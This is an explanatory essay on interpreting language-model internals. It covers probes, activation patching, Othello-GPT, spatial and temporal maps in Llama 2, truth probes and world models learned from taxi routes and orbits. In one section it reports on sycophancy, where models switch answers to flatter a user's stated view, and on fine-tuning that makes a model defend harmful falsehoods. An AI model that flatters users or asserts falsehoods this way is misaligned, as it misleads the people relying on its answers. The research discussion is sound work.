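The probe's value changes by arithmetic alone, so the evidence has to come from the model's output. If the model uses this direction as a record of latitude, it should now answer that July is a winter month in Turin, but still answer that people there speak Italian. If both answers change, either the direction encodes more than latitude or the push was large enough to disrupt the model. Pushing the activation equally far in random directions helps check for disruption.

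The other kind of intervention swaps in an activation from a different input. Researchers run the model on a question about Melbourne and save the activation at the city's name. They then run it on the same question about Turin, replace Turin's activation with the saved one, and let the model continue. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention, and other researchers call it activation patching. Its advantage is that the network itself produced the new activation, whereas a long push can create one unlike any the network normally produces.

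However, the swap also copies everything else the activation encodes about Melbourne. The model might then give the right season for Melbourne because the swap changed which city it represents, not because it uses a record of latitude. Researchers can choose two cities that differ in little except latitude, or swap only the part along the probe's direction, by choosing α so that the probe's value for Turin becomes its value for Melbourne. A failed intervention is also inconclusive, because the model may store the same information elsewhere.

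### The Othello board

The best-known use of these methods concerns Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A player must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of their own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can therefore change several squares besides the one given in the game record.

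In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, such as "E3", and the network had no information about the rules or the shape of the board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games could not explain this accuracy, because a network trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02% on the original test games.

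A 2025 philosophical paper, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explains the next step with an analogy. You are playing Othello and keep hearing calls that nearly always name a legal next move. Then you find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your board. You would naturally conclude that the caller uses the seeds to keep track of the game. Probing a model is like looking for the seeds, and intervening on it is like moving one to see whether the next call changes.

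Li and colleagues first trained linear probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The error rate never fell below 20%, not much better than the roughly 27% for a network with random parameters. They then tried a probe with one extra layer of computation. Its error rate was 1.7% on the trained network's best layer and about 26% on the same layer of a random network. The probe is therefore unlikely to have been working out the board from the moves by itself, because it should then have done well on the random network too.

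To find out whether Othello-GPT used this information, the researchers changed its activations until the board the probe read from them differed from the real one by a single disc. They had to edit several successive layers, because later layers also draw on activations from earlier in the game. In one example, the next layer changed the disc back after the first edit, but stopped once they had repeated the edit in later layers.

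If the network uses the board, its predictions should be legal on the altered board, even when they are illegal in the real game. If the altered board had ten legal moves, for example, the researchers took the network's ten most probable moves and counted each illegal move included and each legal move missing as an error, so one wrong choice counted as two errors. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged. In another 1,000 cases, which used altered boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59.

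We would expect this if a state is about the board and wrong about one disc. The rest of the system treats the false value as it would a true one, as in the circuit that compared photographs. The impossible boards are especially good evidence, because nothing in training could have taught the network which moves to predict for them.

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the first study had been probing for the wrong property. They trained a linear probe to tell whether each square held the current player's disc, the opponent's disc, or nothing, and it was 99.6% accurate on the same network. The choice of property matters because a linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the numbers in the activation. If one of those numbers is 1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the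 opponent's, a black disc gives 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. To recover the colour, a probe would have to multiply that number by something that depends on whose turn it is, which a weighted sum can't do.

Their interventions were also simpler. They added the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activation in each layer. Changing a disc's owner this way led to an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention, and erasing a disc led to 0.02, compared with 2.73. Both studies found that the network has a record of the board and uses it, but they describe the record differently. Someone who stopped after the first linear probe might have concluded that there was no such record.

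Nanda and colleagues also found that the internal board does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes had the right set of legal moves in a layer before the probe could find the complete board. This happened more often as the game's board filled up. Simpler rules may work near the end, when most empty squares are legal moves. Changing the internal board still changed the predictions in these late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network may use it along with these rules.

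Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the result to other networks in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, training seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision, and say the models learned very similar features. This similarity suggests that the features reflect the game rather than an accident of one network's training. But part of the task may be easier than it looks, because a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer version of Othello-GPT, according to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023).

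In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), Li, Viégas and Wattenberg count a world model as learned only if no function as simple as the probe could recover it directly from the input. In Othello, a record of which squares are empty would not count, because a square is empty until it appears in the list of moves. The colours of the discs are harder to recover, since they depend on which discs each move trapped.

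### Maps of places and dates

Othello-GPT is a small network that performs only one task. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark looked for something similar in Llama 2, a family of general language models from Meta. They ran tens of thousands of names and titles through the models and trained linear probes to recover locations and dates. The table shows results for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters.

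| Dataset | R² | Proximity error, ordinary test | Proximity error, whole block held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

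An item's proximity error is the share of other items whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own predicted position is. If the probe puts 7 out of every 100 other places closer to Turin's true location than it puts Turin, the error for Turin is 0.07. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average.

The last column tests whether the model might only have states for countries. Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on data with a whole country missing, then tested them on places in that country. A probe that relied on a separate state for each country would have no weight for the missing one. The probes did worse than before but much better than chance, and they tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark treat this as only weak evidence that the model has its own map, which the probe has to convert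 into latitude and longitude. The model might instead have states for larger regions, such as southern Europe, that include the missing country. The evidence is stronger for dates, since leaving out a whole century or decade made little difference to the probes.

The result for New York raises another problem. If a probe puts a school in the wrong borough, the model may have the wrong location for it, or the probe may have decoded the correct location incorrectly. To check, you could ask the model which subway stops are near the school. If its answers put the school in the same wrong place as the probe does, that is some evidence that the mistake is the model's.

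Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a probe's good predictions don't show that the model uses the information. To test this, they found a single unit in the smallest Llama 2 model whose value rose and fell with the release dates of songs, films and books. Fixing this unit at different values changed which decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. This is evidence that the model uses the information, but it comes from only three works. *More than Correlation* (2023), a separate study, also used linear probes to recover latitude and longitude in other models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo.

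More recent work on the same data supports the main finding but suggests that coordinates are too simple a description. An ordinary probe is trained to recover a quantity that researchers chose in advance. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) introduces a probe that also learns which functions of that quantity are easiest to recover. In the smallest Llama 2 model, it found a function of location that a linear probe recovers more accurately than latitude or longitude. Other functions distinguish individual American states, and functions of time distinguish decades. The model therefore seems to represent a place by its position on a curved surface in many dimensions, from which a probe can recover coordinates, among other things.

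Modell also tested whether the model uses its representation of dates, this time with 1,400 works. For each target year from 1950 to 2020, he added the corresponding vector to the activation at the end of the work's title and recorded how likely the model was to give a year within two years of the target. The interventions had some success, working best at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on when the work came out. They had no effect from layer 20 onwards, even though probes recover dates about as well there as in the middle layers. By layer 20, the model has probably passed the date on to the position where it predicts the year, so a probe at the title would be reading a copy that the model no longer uses to answer the question.

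Modell's method assumes that a work's date is independent of everything else the activation encodes about the work. Songs don't fit this assumption well, because artists and genres belong to particular decades. A direction that seems to distinguish the 1960s from the 1990s might partly distinguish soul from grunge. In the interventions, the model responds with years near the target. This reduces the worry but doesn't remove it, because a model could also work out a year from a genre.

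### Features without labels

All of these probes start with a property that somebody thought to look for. If a model groups things in ways we have no word for, researchers need a method that proposes properties by itself. Most such methods rely on superposition, which Modell describes as the hypothesis that a network represents several concepts at once by adding their vectors. If the vectors are nearly at right angles, a network can have more of them than there are numbers in the activation, with little interference.

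A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the addition. It is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations, with no labels. In a common version, it converts an activation *h* into a much longer list of numbers

*a* = ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then tries to rebuild the activation as *ĥ* = *W*₂*a* + *b*₂. Training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λΣ*a*ᵢ,

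so the autoencoder has to rebuild the activation accurately while keeping most of the numbers in *a* at zero. Each number in *a* is a feature, and each column of *W*₂ is the direction that its feature adds to the activation. Some concepts may need several directions, as the curved surfaces for places and dates do. Modell mentions work by Engels and colleagues that looks for these by grouping the autoencoder's directions into clusters.

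Training produces features without names. To name one, a person or another model usually looks at the texts for which its value is highest and describes what they have in common. That description is a hypothesis about what the feature tracks, and saying that the feature refers to that thing is a stronger claim. Suppose those texts all mention Turin. The feature might track the city, the word "Turin", or northern Italian industry. You could test it on a sentence about "the capital of Piedmont", which is about the city but doesn't name it, and on one about Turin, New York, a village with the same name. If the feature's value is high for the village and low for the capital of Piedmont, "the word 'Turin'" is a better label. You could also raise its value while the model answers a question about Milan and see whether the answer changes to one that suits Turin.

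Single units in a network raise the same issue. Gurnee and Tegmark call one unit in Llama 2 a "space neuron" because its value varies with location. When they set it to zero, the ten passages where the model's predictions worsened most were all about climate, such as which climate category a town belongs to. The unit might track location, which helps the model predict climate, or it might track something closer to climate, which varies with location. We can't tell which from these examples alone.

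In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One unit in the network very reliably indicated whether a review was positive or negative. Fixing the unit at one value made the network produce positive text, and fixing it at another made the text negative. Li and colleagues, who discuss this example in a 2025 paper, treat the unit as a model of the reviewer's state of mind. The intervention supports saying that the unit tracks "sentiment", but it fits equally well with the unit tracking the tone of the review. The two would differ if a paid reviewer praised a product they hated. The unit would almost certainly follow the praise, since the network has only the review's text.

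### The city and the texts about it

A probe can tell two quantities apart only if they differ somewhere in the data. This matters most for distinguishing a thing from what people write about it. In accurate texts, a city's stated location is its real location, so every result for one is also a result for the other.

Li and colleagues (2025) add that the texts may already contain the map. People tend to mention neighbouring cities in similar contexts, and a simple linear function of how often words occur together recovers some geography. They conclude that showing that Llama 2 has *learned* a map, in their sense, would take more work. Even if it hasn't, the map may still be about more than text, just as a tracing of a surveyor's map of Italy is still a map of Italy, although the person who traced it did no surveying.

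Othello mostly avoids this difficulty because a list of legal moves determines the position of the discs. The network's training games contained no mistakes that could make the text and the board disagree, so the experiments can't show what happens when a model learns about something from false reports.

Suppose a model's training texts all put Turin in Sicily but describe every other city correctly. Researchers train a probe for latitude on the model's activations for the other cities, and when they apply it to the activation for Turin, the probe gives a Sicilian latitude. They then move that activation north along the probe's direction, and the model starts recommending warmer clothes for a winter visit. These results would show that the state carries a latitude and that the model uses it. They would not show whether the state is about Turin itself, and therefore wrong, or about what the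 texts say, and therefore right.

More probes and swaps of the same kind would not settle which description is right, because both predict the same values and outputs. Someone who accepts teleosemantics would ask instead whether training kept the model's map because it helped the model give true answers about where cities are, or only because it helped the model predict what people write.

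## Finding what a model believes when it may be wrong

Researchers might have good evidence that one of a model's internal states is about Turin without knowing whether the model believes that Turin is in Sicily. They could ask the model, but its answer can depend on more than what it believes.

### Answers that don't match beliefs

A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 may say that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether models believe such statements, using ten historical figures and five general types of people from past eras. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers for each. The model then answered as the character 98% of the time when asked about its identity, such as where it was born.

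Next, they wrote a falsehood from the character's era into the model's side of a conversation and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model stood by the falsehood only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true claims that the character would also have accepted. It often took back the falsehood while still speaking as the character, which suggests that the claim about the aether was mostly part of the performance.

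Models also change their answers to agree with users, which is called sycophancy. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked models science and mathematics questions twice. The second time, they added a short biography of a user, such as someone with a PhD in mathematics from Berkeley, who believed a particular answer was right. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a lie, because they took its first answer to show what it believed. But the model may have changed its mind, since a mathematician's opinion is evidence that could sensibly sway someone who wasn't sure of the answer. To tell a lie from a change of mind, you would have to check whether the model still relied on the new answer when the user's opinion no longer mattered.

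Even without a role or an opinionated user, the wording of a question can change a model's answer. According to *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024), when prompts allowed the answer "unsure", models sometimes gave it in place of a correct answer. The paper also reports that a model may name Seattle as the capital of Washington state while still giving "Olympia" a high probability. Goldstein and Levinstein consider it an open question whether a model's outputs are stable enough across situations for us to explain them by its beliefs and desires.

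### Four standards for a belief

Economists studying people can get around some of these problems by offering bets. If you would rather win a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows, you presumably think rain is more likely. A model can't collect the dollar, so Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking inside the model for a state that marks claims as true or false and helps determine the output. They set four standards for such a state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet these standards to varying degrees.

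**Accuracy** requires the true-or-false marks read from a model's internal state to be mostly right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs. If true beliefs don't help to explain why a model performs well, there is little point in attributing beliefs to it. This standard rules out states that have nothing to do with truth, such as one that varies with the length of a sentence. But researchers can only check accuracy on settled facts, which share other features that a probe could track instead of truth, such as being easy to verify online. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes for accuracy alone and got impressive scores. Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* then tested the probes on sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had presumably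 picked up something that went with truth only in sentences without "not".

A test for **coherence** would have ruled those probes out. If a state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording either sentence shouldn't change the result. It should mark "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" as true only if it marks both parts as true. Researchers can check for coherence without knowing the facts. For example, a coherent state should mark "The number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even" as true, and researchers don't need to know which it is to check that. But because coherence doesn't depend on the facts, it can't identify beliefs on its own. A state that recorded what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories could be perfectly coherent even if the model didn't believe the stories.

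**Uniformity** requires the same state, read in the same way, to mark truth on every subject, from cities to numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model could track truth differently for each subject, but researchers would then struggle to read its beliefs on any subject where they didn't already know the answers. A state that records what most people think could be just as uniform as one that records what the model thinks.

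**Use** requires the model to rely on the state as it would on a belief. Suppose you ask whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers push the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. This standard rules out information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. However, a change in outputs is not enough to show use, because a state that only made the model sound more confident would also change them. It is also hard to say which change would be appropriate without knowing the model's aim, since a model that aims to deceive you needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does.

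### Reading truth or reading belief

Most searches for such a state use a truth probe, a linear probe that researchers train on true and false statements. From the activation *h* at the end of a statement, it computes

*p* = σ(*w*·(*h* − μ)),

where μ is the average activation, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *p* is the probability that the statement is true. The weights *w* give what researchers call a truth direction. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found truth directions that carried over from one topic to another. They also showed that changing activations along them affected whether a model judged a statement to be true.

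But the labels for this training come from the facts, not from the model's beliefs. Suppose the model is wrong about 20 of 100 statements, including one about who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. The table compares three probes.

| Probe | Statements it labels correctly | Statements where it matches the model's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Reads truth perfectly | 100 | 80 |
| Reads belief perfectly | 80 | 100 |
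| Reads truth, with 20 random errors | 80 | About 68 |

The probe in the top row can't be measuring belief, even though it would look the best. The model's activations may contain correct information that the model doesn't rely on, or the probe may have found something that correlates with truth, such as how often people write a statement.

A score of 80 isn't enough either, because a probe of belief has to miss the same 20 statements as the model. If a probe makes 20 errors at random, only about four of them will fall on those statements. The probe and the model will then both be right about 64 statements and both wrong about four, so they will agree on 68.

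If the model were right about all 100 statements, a perfect probe of truth and a perfect probe of belief would give identical results. Researchers therefore need to test probes on statements the model is wrong about, with some other evidence that it believes the falsehoods. Training a probe on the correct labels for such statements is also a problem, because it penalises the probe for reading the model's false beliefs. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, reduced this problem by training mostly on questions the model could answer correctly.

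Another good source of evidence about what a model believes is whether it takes back a wrong answer without being asked. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) tested this. Asked for a politician born in New York City, a model might name Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago. Yang and Jia kept wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked about the details separately, then let it continue from the answer. Three models took back between about 1.5% and 26% of these answers, depending on the model and the questions.

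Yang and Jia trained truth probes on answers to unrelated questions and applied them to these cases. The probes were poor at separating the models' right answers from their wrong ones, but much better at predicting which answers the models would take back. This is roughly what we should expect if the probes track the models' beliefs. Yang and Jia then moved the activation at the end of the answer along a similar direction. Pushing it towards "incorrect" made the models take back over 70% of their answers, including correct ones, and pushing it towards "correct" made them take back almost none.

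This is the best evidence so far that a truth probe can read something closer to what a model believes than to what is true. But the same model would give Clinton's real birthplace if asked directly. Yang and Jia call what the probe reads a "momentary" belief, and it seems closer to a passing judgement than to a belief the model relies on across tasks.

### How far truth probes carry over

Researchers usually report a probe's success as an AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe scores every false statement above every true one.

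Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but these probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic answers. A probe trained on all the kinds together, including sycophantic answers, did well on each of them, so a probe's failure to generalize doesn't prove that the model lacks a general truth direction.

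It is less clear that the joint probe detects sycophantic lies. If the model sometimes changed its mind because an expert disagreed, it believed its new answers, and a probe of belief should not mark them as false. The joint probe may instead have learned to recognise when the model had switched answers. The general direction also did badly on the test of use, since adding it to the activations of a smaller Llama model slightly weakened that model's preference for right answers over wrong ones. Most of the subject-specific directions slightly strengthened that preference.

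Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined every layer of four models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect by the fourth layer. But from the fourth layer to the tenth, its AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0, so it labeled true sentences false and false sentences true. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Asking the model "Is the following correct?" before each statement also changed the truth direction considerably.

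Harder statements were a more lasting problem for the probes. One task was to judge whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on a version with two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on this task, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the task itself. Probes for one-step arithmetic also did much worse on sums with two or three steps. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are less universal than others have claimed. But they didn't compare the probes' outputs with the models' own answers. If a small model can't work out a three-step sum, it may have no belief about the result, and a probe of belief should then be no better than chance.

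*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) had been more favourable, reporting that truth probes generalise well to logical variations of a statement and to question answering. Poulis and colleagues describe its results as strong for simple logical variations but weaker for broad sets of questions. The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, and both support using a probe mainly on statements like those it was trained on.

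Sturgeon and colleagues also used truth probes to score statements in their models, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Fine-tuning on in-character answers raised the score of the era's falsehoods by only 0.05. A more thorough method, training on a written account of a character's outlook, raised it by 0.12, and the model defended 62% of the falsehoods. For comparison, they trained a model on bad medical advice, which can make a model endorse harmful claims on many unrelated subjects. This raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of the false statements it was tested on. A larger rise in probe scores therefore doesn't always mean that a model will defend more falsehoods.

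Sturgeon and colleagues' most useful result for the 100-statement problem concerns individual falsehoods. The role-playing model defended about 7% of those whose probe score was one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. Since all these statements are false, a probe that measured only truth should have scored them alike. They acknowledge that the differences in score might reflect how plausible each statement sounds. But how much training had changed a statement's score was also linked to whether the model defended it, which makes plausibility a less likely explanation.

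### Correct answers that the model doesn't give

A truth probe that outperforms the model might have found correct information that the model isn't using. Gekhman and colleagues looked for such information in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each of about 1,700 questions, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then measured knowledge as

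*K* = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all such pairs).

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. There were two correct answers, "Volvo", which the model had produced, and "Volvo Buses", which the researchers had to add. Pairing each of these with each of the four incorrect answers gives eight pairs. If we score each answer by how likely the model is to produce it, the correct answer scores higher in three pairs, so *K* is 0.375. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.01. A probe on the model's activations scored the correct answer higher in all eight pairs, so its *K* was 1.

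Across all the questions, the probes had a higher *K* than the best measure based on the model's outputs, even when that measure came from asking the model whether an answer was right. The average gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

A probe can rank an answer first without marking it as true. In the Volvo example, the probe gave its top answer, "Volvo Buses", a probability of only 0.465, so a true-or-false test based on it would have rejected all six answers. Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose among the sampled answers. This raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7% on average, but it was the researchers, not the model, who used the information.

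A probe might get the right answer to an arithmetic problem by doing the sum itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained probes to predict the first digit of the correct sum, which they could do even when the model's answer was wrong. If the probes were adding the numbers themselves, they should have succeeded in any layer where a probe could read those numbers. They were highly accurate only in deeper layers, which suggests that the model had worked out the correct sum and then failed to output it.

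Two recent papers find that models may also make little use of an internal record of their own mistakes. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe on activations separated right from wrong reasoning with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a text-only classifier. For 65% of the wrong solutions, the model stated high confidence while the probe indicated an error. Yet removing the "error" direction from the activations improved accuracy by at most 4%. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe detected deliberately inserted errors with an AUROC above 0.98, but its score didn't predict whether an error would reach the final answer.

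If a model must use a belief to count as having it, it isn't clear that these models believe their reasoning is wrong. A failed intervention isn't conclusive, but this one contrasts sharply with Yang and Jia's experiments, in which a change along the probe's direction had a large effect on what the model did next.

### When most of the beliefs are false

The accuracy standard is hard to apply to a model that is wrong about most things. Herrmann and Levinstein link the standard to Davidson's principle of charity and apply it only to questions where we have reason to expect true beliefs. To interpret a stranger's language, you would start with sentences about whether it is raining and leave monetary policy for later. Similarly, if a model is right about cities but wrong about mathematicians, researchers can identify the internal state that marks truth in claims about cities, then look for the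 same state in claims about Peano. This relies on uniformity across the two topics but doesn't require the model to be right about Peano.

Suppose someone trains a model on text in which nearly every factual claim is false. There may be no subject on which we can expect its beliefs to be true. Researchers who insisted on accuracy would reject the state that held its beliefs, and might choose another that happened to correlate with the truth. Herrmann and Levinstein recognise that specially prepared training data could have this effect, and suggest that it might then be better to ask whether the beliefs are reasonable given what the model has read. But a state that matches the training text might only record what the text said.

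A better reply is to rely on coherence and use instead. Suppose we find a state that separates claims into two groups, but we don't know which group the model takes to be true. Comparing claims with their denials won't tell us, because the state will put a claim and its denial in opposite groups either way. We can instead compare a combined claim with its parts. Say the state puts "Turin is in Sicily" in the first group, and both "Peano was a sailor" and "Turin is in Sicily and Peano was a sailor" in the second. If the model took the second group to be true, it would accept the combined claim while rejecting half of it. So if the model is coherent, it must take the first group to be true, and we can work this out without knowing whether any of the claims are true.

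Researchers can then look at how the model uses a record to tell its beliefs from other coherent records, such as what most people think or what happens in a story. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest checking whether a model performs better when its false beliefs become true, but a model trained to predict false text might perform worse. It makes more sense to check whether its outputs change as the claim implies. If the model believes that Turin is in Sicily, it should tell someone travelling from Turin to Milan to cross the Strait of Messina. If researchers push the mark for that claim towards falsity, the model should stop giving this advice, but its directions from Palermo should stay the same.

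This reply works well for a model with many separate false beliefs, but less well for one trained on text with "hot" and "cold" swapped throughout. That model's claims about temperature would be coherent, and it would use them consistently when giving advice. Both tests would give the same results whether it had false beliefs about heat or had true beliefs and used "hot" to mean cold. To tell which, researchers would have to determine what its words and internal states refer to, which would require evidence from outside the model, such as where its words came from.

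## Accurate predictions without the right laws

A model can learn about a subject without reading any statements about it. Suppose you train a network only on the past positions of planets. You can't ask it what law gravity obeys, and it hasn't read a false one, such as an inverse cube law. If it has beliefs about gravity, they are implicit in how it generalizes to new cases.

We may not be able to infer an AI system's beliefs from its accurate predictions. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets very accurately using geometric rules, such as the rule that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Kepler didn't need Newton's force to make his predictions, so a network might also predict orbits well with no internal state about force,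 or with one whose values are wrong.

### A map with impossible streets

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied this problem with streets instead of planets. They used records of taxi rides in Manhattan to generate routes, each with a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next turn. The transformers predicted a legal turn nearly 100% of the time.

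That is weaker evidence of a map than it sounds. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full. Vafa and colleagues therefore also tested longer sequences. Two routes that end at the same intersection can be continued in exactly the same ways, so a model with an accurate map should accept the same continuations after both. The models often failed this test. When the researchers drew the map implied by the models' routes, it had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The models also did badly when forced to take detours.

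In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of one of these models, trained on random routes, and found a much better map than its outputs implied. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They then edited the activations to encode a different intersection, from which the taxi would need a different turn to reach its destination. In 200 test cases, the model chose the right turn for the new intersection 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection instead.

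The impossible streets came mostly from the model losing track of its position. On long rides that were still far from their destination, the signal for the current intersection became weak and signals for other intersections interfered with it. The model then favoured turns that were legal at those other intersections. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct intersection, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. This suggests that the model's map was good, since supplying the right position should not have helped so much if the map itself had been wrong.

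This explanation doesn't cover every taxi model. In two others, trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes, the researchers could reliably identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections. These models had an internal record of the direction to the destination, which may account for many of their correct turns. They almost never completed a ride with forced detours, so they may have lacked a map.

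### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the inductive bias probe, which tests how a network learns new tasks. Unlike an ordinary probe, it doesn't read activations. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to fill gaps in its data in one way rather than another. If you see three points in a straight line, you will probably guess that the next one lies on the same line, although infinitely many curves pass through all three.

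One of their tests uses walks along a line of five positions. Each walk starts at position 1, and each move is left, right or stay. A walk's state is the position where it ends, and that position determines which moves are legal next. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state.

The researchers first train a network to predict the next move in many walks. They then label each position 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune the network on 100 walks paired with the labels of their final positions, and record the labels it gives to other walks. They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, starting each time from the network as it was before fine-tuning. If the network groups walks by where they end, it should give the two walks above the same label every time, even if that label is sometimes wrong.

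If φ(*x*) is the state that sequence *x* leads to, and *m*(*x*) is the label the fine-tuned network gives it, the two scores are

R-IB = P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) when φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′))

D-IB = 1 − P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) when φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′)).

R-IB measures whether the network respects states, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes them. Both are necessary, because a network that gave every walk the label 1 would respect states perfectly but distinguish none of them. After rescaling, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would get.

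On the five-position line, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them, even though its top prediction for the next move was always legal. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored much higher, at 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, where the state is the position of all the discs, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves made the network worse at distinguishing boards.

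A likely reason is that the network had learned to group boards by their legal next moves. It scored 0.46 at distinguishing pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at distinguishing pairs with different legal moves. This grouping makes sense for a network that only had to predict moves, but it is a poor basis for tasks that depend on the whole board.

These results don't contradict the experiments in which changing Othello-GPT's internal board changed its predicted moves. A network can use a record of the board to predict moves without relying on it when it learns something new. Vafa and colleagues' results also suggest that their transformer had useful information about the discs. When they fine-tuned it to judge which colour had more discs, it was 96% accurate, compared with 75% for a transformer without the earlier training. So a low score on the inductive bias probe isn't enough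 to show that a network lacks a record of the state.

### Orbits without forces

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, gave each bin its own token, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Even a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets had stayed still.

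In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a solar system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. States vary continuously, so two systems almost never have exactly the same state. The researchers therefore compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. If the oracle's predictions for two orbits are similar across many small tasks, the network's should be too. After fine-tuning on 100 such tasks, the network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

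They also tested the network on force itself. The gravitational force between a planet and its star is

*F* = *G m*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in thousands of solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find out what law its predictions followed.

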